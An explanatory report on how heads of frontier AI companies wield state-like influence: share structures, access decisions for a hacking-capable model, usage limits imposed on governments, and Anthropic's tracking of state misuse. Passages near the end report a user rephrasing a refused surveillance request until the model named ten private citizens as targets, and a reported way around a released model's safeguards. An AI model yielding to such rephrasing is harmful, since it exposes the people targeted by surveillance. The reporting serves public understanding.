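# Leaders of Frontier AI Companies as Geopolitical Actors

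## What makes the head of an AI company a geopolitical actor?

A frontier AI company builds general-purpose AI models whose performance is at or near the best available. Sam Altman leads OpenAI, Dario Amodei leads Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, a division of Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg's Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX compete with them, as do Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. These companies' models write software, sift large volumes of text and images, and find weaknesses in computer systems, often with little human help. A government can use the same abilities for intelligence work, surveillance, military planning and cyber attack, and must expect others to do the same. The international lawyer Chesterman (2026) notes in *Architecture Without an Architect* that by mid-2026 worries about hacking had led the Trump administration to provide for voluntary government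 scrutiny of frontier models before release.

A geopolitical actor is a person or body whose own choices change relations between states or the security of a state. A factory that ships whatever a defence ministry orders affects national security, but it is not a geopolitical actor in this sense because the ministry makes the choices. State-like influence is practical power over matters governments usually decide, held without a government's legal authority or public mandate. Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind others, as distinct from the ability to make them. A government in exile may have the right to rule but no means of doing so. A company may be able to switch off a service that an army depends on, even though it has no public mandate to make that choice.

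### Lobbying, supplying, setting conditions, deciding

People use the word "influence" for at least four different dealings between companies and governments.

- Lobbying means trying to persuade officials, or helping to elect sympathetic ones. The officials still decide. Musk put nearly $300 million into Donald Trump's 2024 presidential campaign, according to the political scientist Ian Bremmer, in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*.
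- Supplying means giving a government a capability it lacks. Within days of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, SpaceX shipped in terminals for Starlink, its satellite internet service, and kept the country online.
- Setting conditions means supplying with limits on use, which the government may accept, refuse or try to escape by going elsewhere. Amodei asked the US Department of Defense not to use Anthropic's model Claude for lethal decisions or for mass domestic surveillance.
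- Deciding in a government's place means making a choice that would normally fall to a president or a defence minister. Months after the Starlink terminals arrived, Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea so that it could send sea drones against Russian naval targets. Musk feared escalation and refused.

Starlink shows the fourth relation more plainly than any AI case so far, though it is not an AI model. The Crimea episode establishes that Musk made the choice, but not that he single-handedly altered the course of the war, as Bremmer concludes, since nobody knows what the drones would have achieved. It also shows how quickly a supplier can become a decider. SpaceX was providing the same service in both cases, and Ukraine presumably had no comparable alternative when Musk said no. Whether a supplier's condition becomes a decision depends a good deal on whether the government has another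 supplier.

*AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) sorts corporate power into three kinds by how it works. Instrumental power is direct and visible, as in lobbying. Structural power comes from a company's position. A firm that dominates its market, or that governments think is too big to fail, can shape the agenda without lobbying. Discursive power is the ability to shape what people want and regard as normal. Structural and discursive power are harder to observe, so looking only at lobbying budgets would miss much of the power AI companies have over governments.

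### The company's power and its leader's

Most of the power in these dealings belongs to the company, which owns the model, holds the contracts and employs the engineers. A new chief executive would inherit all of that. The leader's personal power is limited to the decisions, or parts of decisions, that someone else in the job would have made differently under the same board and owners.

The head of an AI company has the most secure discretion when they control the shareholder votes. Zuckerberg controls more than half the votes at Meta with less than 15% of the shares, so the other shareholders cannot outvote him.

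Amodei's position is weaker. He owns only about 2% of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The company went public in November 2026 with five classes of stock, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, sets out. A single share, Class F, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, and a company that the seven co-founders own together holds it. If most of the seven cannot agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. It lapses once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days. So Amodei commands the founders' majority only when at least three of the other six side with him. (One of the six is his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, who also chairs the board.)

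Even if Anthropic's founders vote together, they elect only three of its seven directors. The other four seats belong to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of outsiders meant to hold the company to its public mission. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Amazon and Google hold shares with no votes except where the law requires them. Employees have a small formal role. When the trust names one particular director, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, a board committee can withhold its approval and put the matter to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

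Boards appoint and dismiss chief executives, so the directors chosen by the trust could in principle remove Amodei against the founders' wishes, though nobody has tried this. The trustees also fill their own vacancies, so the arrangement gives the public no say in what Amodei does, however well it restrains him.

OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Staff revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and four days later Altman returned while most of the directors who had removed him left, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). His return did not depend on owning shares, since he holds no equity in OpenAI, as he told an interviewer in October 2026 (Dina, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*, 2026). Formally, he answers to a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the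 commercial business. The foundation's interests in that business were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out. Investors and employees are usually counted among the limits on a chief executive, but in this case their support returned him to office. That support is less secure than Zuckerberg's voting control because they can withdraw it.

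Public standing is the least formal source of discretion, and abroad it may matter more than shareholdings. Heads of government want to meet the person whose name they know. On 29 September 2026, Trump met AI executives at the White House, including Amodei and Zuckerberg, and then held a press briefing with them. Ministers tend to treat a promise from such a person as a commitment by the company, even if the board has not approved it. Hassabis has this standing but lacks corporate independence because he runs one division of a larger corporation and answers to superiors.

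### Company-states and structural power

Writers on AI companies often compare them with the East India Company, the English trading corporation founded in 1600. In *The Company-State* (2011), the historian Philip Stern describes the early Company as a political body and a "corporate sovereign" that collected taxes and made war well before its victory at the Battle of Plassey in 1757. He disputed historians' long-held view that the Company was a merchant that drifted into ruling India after that battle. According to Peers's (2012) review of the book, by the late 1680s the Company was at war with Siam and with the Nawab of Bengal, and it had recently put down a rebellion at Bombay. It also struck its own coins. Its officials in Madras decided who could carry an umbrella, and in 1687 it gave the city a mayor and twelve aldermen.

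Stern argues that a corporation that governed people looked less strange in the seventeenth century than it would today, because the nation state was not yet the normal holder of sovereign power. The East India Company's foreign policy did not always match London's, but Parliament gradually reduced this autonomy. The Company also gave up some independence in return for the Admiralty's help against pirates and rivals. In the late 1690s its opponents formed a competing company by Act of Parliament, and the two merged in 1709. After the Indian Rebellion of 1857, the Government of India Act 1858 transferred the Company's territories, armies and administration to the Crown.

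AI companies have no territory or armies. They do not collect taxes or run courts that can hang people, as the East India Company did at St Helena. Just as importantly, the Company governed under a royal charter that granted it public authority, although it stretched the terms. No charter gives an AI company authority over how an army fights. "State-like influence" therefore describes these companies better than "sovereignty."

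Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, described power in a way that does not require military force. In a passage from *States and Markets* (1988), reproduced in Gwynn's *Trade as a Secondary Structure*, she distinguished structural power from relational power. Relational power is the ability to make another party do a particular thing, while structural power is the ability to set the conditions under which others must act, or in Strange's words "the power to decide how things shall be done". She traced structural power to control over security, production, credit, and knowledge. Power over knowledge belongs to those who possess knowledge and can restrict access to it or set the terms of access, and Strange remarked that this power may easily lie partly beyond the reach of any state.

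That fits a frontier AI company closely. Suppose a developer gives a new model to a dozen governments but not to a thirteenth. The thirteenth must now plan its cyber defences around what its neighbours have and it lacks, even though the developer has not ordered it to do anything. Strange, however, was arguing against the view that the United States had lost its dominance, and she held that the American government and the corporations dependent on it together still had structural power. On that reading, OpenAI's or Anthropic's control over access to knowledge is part of American power rather than independent of it.

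### From "technopolar" to "silicon sovereigns"

In 2021 Bremmer, who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, published "The Technopolar Moment" in *Foreign Affairs*. A technopolar order is one in which large technology companies rival states for geopolitical influence. His own summary of the essay, *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, starts with the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Without orders from anyone in government, Facebook and Twitter removed Trump from their platforms, payment companies cut him off, and Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network that rioters had used. Bremmer argued that technology companies hold sovereignty over digital space because they created it and write its rules. He also granted that the companies' servers and staff are on some state's territory, so governments can still exert power over them if they choose to.

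Bremmer distinguished the newer companies from those like the East India Company. The older companies, he wrote, worked in physical space and through governments, which stayed at least nominally in charge. Stern's history makes the claim about governments hard to accept for the East India Company's first century and a half, when it fought its own wars. The claim about physical space holds up better, since the newer companies' power lies mostly in services and software.

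Two years later Bremmer extended the thesis to AI with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running another AI developer, Inflection AI. In *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) write that AI's creators are geopolitical actors "whether they admit it or not". Outside China, they argue, a handful of companies control what the models can do, who can use them, how, and where. They therefore think AI companies should attend international summits and sign the resulting agreements, though without the rights of states. They concede that these companies may draw no legitimacy from democracy or a social contract, but argue for including them because rules made without them would fail.

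One of the two people making that argument ran a company that stood to gain the seat, though the argument should still be judged on its merits. It also moves rather quickly from the claim that companies can obstruct an agreement to the conclusion that they should sign it. Governments routinely consult the industries they regulate without asking them to co-sign treaties. The essay forecast that a few businesses would largely set AI's course for some years, whatever policymakers in Washington or Brussels did. That forecast now looks too strong, given export controls on chips and American scrutiny of models before release.

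Bremmer has since revised his view. In a 2025 essay he describes a hybrid in which technology leaders are gaining influence inside the American state and Chinese firms serve the Communist Party's goals. Srivastava and Bullock likewise expect companies and states to cooperate and compete at once, with neither replacing the other. If Bremmer is right, the discretion that makes an executive a geopolitical actor belongs mainly to those outside China.

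Chesterman (2026), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, suggests that the most important divide in AI and world politics may be between public and private power, because AI is moving economic and increasingly political power away from governments. Most accounts focus instead on divisions between the West and China, or between rich and poor countries. He argues that the shift is hard to reverse because users have an interest in restraining the companies but lack the leverage to do so, and the companies have no interest in restraining themselves where that would reduce their profits. He acknowledges that today's firms lack the East India Company's economic and military weight, but says their cultural and political influence is arguably greater. That claim about influence is hard to test because there is no common scale for comparing military power with the influence of AI products. He thinks it conceivable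 that states could take over AI companies, as happened to the East India Company, but sees no appetite for this at present.

In his later essay, he is more careful about what states have kept. He says they retain formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves, which is the main basis for the objection that governments remain the stronger party. Private companies have gained control of a specific set of decisions: what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it.

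### Why nuclear weapons are a poor guide

Governments decided who would have the atomic bomb. Private contractors built and ran many of the Manhattan Project's facilities, but the US government commissioned the work and owned the result. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, could advise on the atomic bomb and later argue against the hydrogen bomb, but he could not withhold either from the government or choose which allies received them.

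The research behind systems such as ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities, but by 2022, Chesterman reports, industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI Index was tracking. Bremmer and Suleyman point out that private companies control AI models, which are far easier to copy and steal than nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons need particular materials and large, visible plants, which states can guard and inspectors can count.

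This weakens the popular proposal to govern AI through a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees civilian nuclear programmes. Such an agency works through governments that control what it inspects. With AI, a government may instead be a customer that has to negotiate with a company over how it can use the company's model. Whoever negotiates for the company, or can overrule its negotiators, then has a say in a country's defence that Oppenheimer never had.

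## How do private developers gain powers that states usually hold?

A government has to bargain with an AI company only if the company can withhold something the government wants. That depends on four conditions: the capability is scarce, only its maker knows in detail what it can do, governments need it, and they cannot soon replace it. When all four hold, the company has bargaining power, because a refusal to sell hurts the government more than the company. The company also has discretion, because for some weeks or months nobody outside it knows enough to decide for it.

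### What can break the chain

Advanced AI capabilities seldom stay scarce for long. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company kept it from general release. Two months later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

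Some of those models may be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, puts open models about six months behind closed ones. It cites Stanford University figures in which the best closed model leads the best open one by only 3.3% on the Arena leaderboard. Arena ranks models by users' votes, so it is a poor guide to hacking ability. In CEPS's pessimistic scenario, an open equivalent of Mythos could take up to 18 months. Whatever the lag, an open-weight rival ends the maker's control over access without giving that control to a government. Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in early 2025, but Italians could still download the model.

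A state with its own testing body can learn what an AI model can do without relying only on the developer's word. Britain's AI Security Institute has measured models' hacking skills since 2023, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* confirmed that the model was a step up from earlier ones. The model succeeded at 73% of expert-level exercises and took over a simulated company network, a 32-step attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Nobody was defending that network, so the result is little evidence of how the model would do against a well-defended one. Even an expert testing body depends on the developer's cooperation if it has no right to access the model. The institute needed Anthropic's cooperation because the model was not on general sale, and CEPS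 complains that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent weeks asking for access.

It is hard to judge how much governments need a model because its maker supplies much of the evidence. In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), one official says every agency except the Department of War wants Anthropic's models, while another accuses the company of "fear tactics" in its warnings about hacking. Both could be right. The British tests suggest the hacking capability was real, but they don't measure how badly any particular agency needed it.

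Governments can turn to a rival supplier when one company delays access to its model. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new model while EU institutions were still waiting for Anthropic's. This gave the Commission an alternative, but only because a second American company chose to provide it.

The chain also depends on the company being free to refuse. According to the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the US government could pressure an uncooperative company through its purchasing power, export controls, security classification, and priority orders of the kind the Defense Production Act of 1950 allows. The essay predicts that the government will gradually tighten control rather than seize the companies, which would stay private but operate much like regulated infrastructure.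 In China, the party-state already steers developers through model registration, procurement, and the allocation of computing power.

### Knowing what an unreleased model can do

Anthropic and some of its partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public heard of it. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, disclosed that the company had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. For many flaws that had no fix yet, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that lets the company prove later what it knew without revealing it now.

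Intelligence agencies also collect knowledge of software flaws. When the US government finds a flaw, officials from several agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report it or keep it for espionage. Anthropic instead followed the software industry's convention of publishing flaws 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a fix appears if that comes sooner.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, the company had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be serious. Anthropic had reported roughly 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported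 them.

In late May, Anthropic, a private company, knew of several hundred confirmed vulnerabilities in widely used software that the software's maintainers had not heard about. The delay has an innocent explanation, since maintainers were overwhelmed and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. But a foreign intelligence service would have paid a great deal for the list, and the company's own policy governed what happened to it.

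Developers also decide when a capability counts as dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal safety policy, sets thresholds for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for AI that improves itself. OpenAI applies stronger controls to any model that crosses one. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that governments may be unprepared for sudden jumps in capability because developers understand the technology better than regulators do. The Trump administration narrowed this gap in understanding from June 2026 through voluntary pre-release scrutiny, with a 30-day window for testing.

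Developers do not know everything about their own models. Their advantage in knowledge is greatest before release and shrinks once millions of people, some of them hostile, start experimenting. After Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards, Amazon's cloud division reportedly alerted US officials to a way around those safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited.

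### Choosing who gets access

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would have let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs on most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. These skills could help attackers break into systems or help defenders fix the flaws first. With the model's help, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

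Early access to the model mattered because it could help both attackers and defenders, and Anthropic decided who got it first through a programme called Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks, all of them American. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. The announcement named no government as a partner, although the company was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. By the end of April the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American signals intelligence agency, was using the model.

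Institutions without access to Anthropic's Mythos model had to ask the company for it. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reports that the Indian payment companies Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97 Communications pressed to test the model on their own systems. Anthropic's regional head promised British banks access within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). In Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026), Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, argues that all relevant institutions should have such technology, partly because access for a few distorts competition.

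The EU waited longest. Its officials had met Anthropic four or five times by May without getting access to Mythos, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. The company declined to discuss the model with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson said the EU would obtain access "if needed" once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August. That threat may have been weaker than it sounded, because the EU's AI Act applies to models that a developer places on the European market, and a company may avoid the law by not releasing a model there. At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could have access, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports.

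Anthropic's control over who could use the model had limits. In late April it planned to add about 70 companies to the roughly 50 organisations that already had access. The White House opposed this, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials feared misuse, and they worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use. A company spokesperson replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "Compute is not a constraint". The United States had no licensing law for AI models that could have given the objection legal force, but Anthropic still seems to have waited. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the US government and others, it announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200,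 well above the 120 that officials had opposed.

Anthropic published a rough criterion for this second group, which was that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. It estimated that an attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Ten days later, a US export-control order cut foreign users off from the newer Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order led to new calls in Europe for "sovereign AI", meaning models, data centres and chips that a country controls itself (Fortune, *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI*, 2026). Cisco and the security firm Dragos still had access to the older Preview after the order, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*.

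Anthropic needed only a management decision and some contracts to make its original choice, which was to give the model to fifty organisations, most of them private companies, instead of releasing it generally. To make the same choice, the US government would first have had to learn about the model before release, when no law required Anthropic to tell anyone. It would then have needed authority to stop a general release at home, since export controls cover only foreign recipients. It would also have had to set criteria for choosing the organisations and defend them to Congress, and probably in court against the firms left out. Allied governments would have expected to negotiate over their share.

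That difference is also the best argument for what the company did. If rivals were 6 to 12 months behind, a public procedure could easily have used up the whole lead. CEPS thinks it could become a useful norm for developers to show dangerous capabilities to defenders before attackers get them. But it questions who counts as a defender, because early access went to companies that were already large enough to be included. A hospital or a small country's tax office benefits only indirectly, when its suppliers fix their software.

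Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually be best placed to do such work. In October it instead made the selection a standing procedure, with three tiers of access that include access to the newer Mythos 5.1. Security teams now apply to Anthropic, which decides whether to admit them.

### Writing rules for government customers

A usage policy is a developer's rules on what customers, including governments, may do with its models. Customers accept the rules by contract, but the developer can also build them into the product. It trains the model to refuse certain requests, runs separate programs called classifiers to catch others, and closes the accounts of customers who break the rules. A rifle manufacturer has no comparable control over how its rifles are used after they leave the factory.

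When a government is the customer, a developer's usage limits add a private rule on top of public law. According to The Cairo Review, the military objects to Anthropic's limits on lethal decisions and domestic surveillance on the grounds that a vendor should not hold a categorical veto over legal uses. Elected legislators have already decided what the armed forces may do, and a company that forbids more overrules them within its own product. A defender of the limits can answer that legislators wrote most surveillance law before software could read and sort everyone's messages, so a use may be legal only because nobody had considered it. Companies are also generally free to decline work, though a refusal matters more when the government has no other supplier. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits and in early 2026 designated the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers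 national security.

A developer can also enforce its policy only to the extent that it can see what customers are doing. Some customers have arrangements under which Anthropic keeps no record of their conversations. Virologists in countries where the company does not offer its service reached Claude through such an arrangement, and continued after Anthropic had banned the accounts it could identify. A model running on a military's classified network could be equally hard for its developer to observe. The developer would then depend on the contract, the refusals it had trained into the model, and the customer's assurances.

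### Watching hostile states use the model

An AI developer can learn about foreign weapons and surveillance programmes from its own customer records, whereas governments usually rely on spies, intercepted messages or captured equipment. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributed a hacking operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's much longer *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covered accounts that the company had shut down since December 2025. The table lists some of the cases linked to a state or a conflict.

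| Country | What the operators used Claude for | Anthropic's attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Break-ins aimed at more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe, including drone makers | Consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, an espionage group |
| China | Recruiting informants on Uyghur armed units in Syria | A contractor for state security (low confidence) |
| China | Daily briefings for officials on dissidents and foreign media | A contractor with government clients (medium confidence) |
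| Iran | Planning propaganda campaigns | People working in or for three named state institutions |
| United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts, and testimony ghost-written for a UN session | Linked to government officials (high confidence) |
| Mali | Building a system to intercept traffic on all the country's mobile networks | One consultant working for national security authorities |
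| Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | A cell in the north of the country |

Most of the operators were doing familiar work with fewer people. A Chinese religious-affairs intelligence unit shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI is making surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. None of these operators used Anthropic's strongest models. The Yemeni cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong.

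Anthropic made decisions about these cases that a foreign ministry or an intelligence service would make in other settings. It judged who was responsible and with what confidence, closed the accounts, and chose which authorities and companies to inform and whom to name. It publicly tied an influence campaign to officials of the United Arab Emirates, an American partner, whereas a US administration would have weighed the diplomatic cost first. In five cases of worrying biological research, it withheld the countries, the institutions and most of the organisms because the people involved were working scientists whom it did not accuse of meaning harm, and publicity might endanger them.

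Some of the most sensitive material reached Anthropic by accident. Two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, were secretly passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude and collecting the answers to train their models. Through these requests, Anthropic received footage records from hundreds of cameras in the city of Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. It also received working login details for a Russian government database from someone handling data for an agency linked to the defence ministry. An intelligence agency would need legal authority to seek such material and would be accountable for how it used it. Unless a law or court order settles the matter, Anthropic initially decides for itself whether to pass the material to the US government.

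Anthropic argues that AI providers will increasingly have a view of threats that "even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack." This is plausible for what people type into Claude, but outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. The company also has an interest in the conclusion, because the findings support its case for identity checks and for keeping Chinese competitors away from its models. Outside sources do support some of the evidence. Journalists at Forbidden Stories had described one of the surveillance vendors in 2023, and Microsoft had published an account of the Russian group's methods in July 2026.

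The company can detect misuse more reliably than it can stop it. In one case Claude refused to write a Chinese police surveillance report, but the user rephrased the request and obtained guidance naming ten private citizens as targets. The operator of the virologists' platform returned within days of a ban. Mali's government eventually ran its system locally on other models, and the Yemeni cell had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

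Anthropic's choices about whom to block also amount to a kind of foreign policy. It banned a Chinese defence researcher whose software ranked air-defence targets, with a test scenario set in Taiwan. Meanwhile, the NSA was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and the US military used Claude in its operations in Iran. Many people in democracies would make roughly the same choices, but the Chinese government is unlikely to see a company that makes them as a neutral supplier.

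### The cost of switching supplier

A developer has more power to impose conditions on a customer that cannot quickly switch to another supplier. An intelligence agency that has built a model into its work has to clear any replacement for secret networks, test it on the agency's own tasks, and rebuild the software written around the old model. Its staff also have to learn where the new model makes mistakes. The more time and money this takes, and the more the agency would lose if the replacement were worse, the more bargaining power the developer has.

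The American government's behaviour in 2026 suggests how far it depended on Anthropic. The Pentagon had barred the company from its contracts, yet by late April the White House was drafting guidance to let other agencies get around the designation and use Mythos, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials probably would not have risked the embarrassment if an equivalent had been available. But the government also reached a deal that spring for AI tools on its classified networks that excluded Anthropic, so it could find other suppliers for general work. It could not immediately replace the new model's hacking ability, though competitors were expected to catch up. Neither episode shows how much money or time a full switch would take.

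Governments depend on developers, but developers also need the government's help with chips, electricity, building permits and access to foreign markets, as The Cairo Review points out. They also rent much of their computing power from a few cloud companies, and Amazon's part in the Fable 5 affair suggests that a cloud company can become a check on the developer it hosts. Smaller countries have less bargaining power than the United States, which can threaten a developer's business. Segal warns that technology companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over tax or content rules. A small state that loses access may have only an open-weight model to fall back on.

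### Are these companies the size of nations?

Commentators often explain the companies' influence by their size. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) calls them "companies the size of industrialized nations". *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (Newman, 2026) puts the market value of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, just below Germany's annual gross domestic product (GDP) and just above Japan's, and Amazon's between the GDPs of Canada and Brazil.

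These comparisons mix two kinds of quantity. Market value is today's price for a claim on all of a company's future profits, while GDP is the value of what a country produces in one year. Nvidia would look far smaller next to a rich country's total wealth, which is usually several times its GDP.

It is fairer to compare what companies earn or spend in a year with what governments spend. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) lists planned capital spending for 2026 of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), by the writer Benjamin Todd, puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $100 billion by July. The British military figure below is an estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and the German figure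 assumes that public spending is about half of GDP.

| Yearly flow | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| US federal spending, fiscal year 2025 | $7 trillion |
| German public spending, all levels of government | $2.5 trillion |
| Planned capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together, 2026 | $740 billion |
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue together, annual rate in July 2026 | $100 billion |
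| British military spending, 2024 | $82 billion |

On this measure, Amazon is less than a tenth the size of the German state, even though its market value exceeds the GDP of some large countries. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic equals about 4% of German public spending. That is more than Britain's military budget, but most of it is already committed to computing power and staff, and neither company can raise taxes if it runs short.

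Company size therefore does little to explain what happened with Mythos. Walmart has far more revenue than Anthropic, but no central bank president has complained about lacking access to its products. Spending on AI is a more useful comparison. According to Segal, the US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the private total covers the whole sector and the public one excludes military research, but a gap of more than thirty to one does much to explain why a scarce capability now appears first inside a company.

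## How do AI executives deal with foreign governments?

On 17 June 2026, G7 leaders had a working lunch with about a dozen technology executives in Évian-les-Bains, France. Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, sat between Amodei and Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce. According to Axios' *New global order*, Altman also met separately with many of the heads of government, who repeatedly told him they wanted AI companies to be dependable partners. Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, each posed with Macron in front of a French flag, sitting in the chair that a visiting president or prime minister usually takes.

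The seating plan at the G7 lunch is weak evidence for Axios's conclusion that AI companies are now "the equivalent of nation-states". France held the G7 presidency and used the lunch to show that AI is not only an American business, so AI companies from all seven countries attended, including Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France and Sakana AI from Japan. Most were far smaller than OpenAI. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, takes the guest list as a sign that the other six governments regard dependence on the United States as a liability. The executives got a hearing, but how much influence they had depends on what they asked for and what the governments did in response.

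### Standards, and who gets access

All three heads of the leading American developers wanted democracies to agree on standards for advanced AI. Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Altman asked for an international forum to set accepted testing standards, analyse risks impartially and give governments a place to cooperate. Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, an anonymous source told CNBC that Amodei also proposed structured access to frontier models, and trade in chips and critical components that would exclude China.

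Amodei and Altman disagreed about how widely to share the technology. Amodei favors a form of containment, in which democracies control who uses any model that can help someone break into a power grid or make a pathogen, and keep the chips needed to build such models away from rivals. Altman said that once guardrails are in place "we must err toward human liberty", and that everyone on Earth should be free to work out how to use AI. He worries that the risks of AI will become an excuse for a few people to hold all the power.

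The disagreement is mostly about whether safeguards survive wide release. If they do, restricting access mainly hurts the people left out, but if they fail, nobody can take back what attackers have already learned or done. The two companies differ less in practice than in the speeches. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, and a month before the summit it had released GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work, only to vetted teams. Each position also suits the company's business, since OpenAI relies largely on a mass audience while Anthropic sells mainly to companies.

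Altman made the most quoted remark of the day: "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." He added that technologists know a lot about AI but have no "special wisdom about humanity". The quotations come from excerpts released by OpenAI, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). Taken at face value, Altman was telling elected leaders that he lacks the legitimacy to make their decisions. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) offers a less charitable interpretation, that he is prepared to govern if the nations do not. It also points out that a common standard would spare the companies from having to comply with differing national rules.

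Both readings could be correct. A better test of the remark is how OpenAI behaves towards governments that have not ceded their responsibilities. The European Union is the obvious case because it has passed the strictest AI law. OpenAI broadly supports that law, according to The Decoder, but in its proposals for Europe it complained of more than 100 technology laws and 270 regulators. The proposals contained many demands and few commitments from OpenAI. The warning may still be sincere, but this suggests that OpenAI wants governments to make rules of a particular kind.

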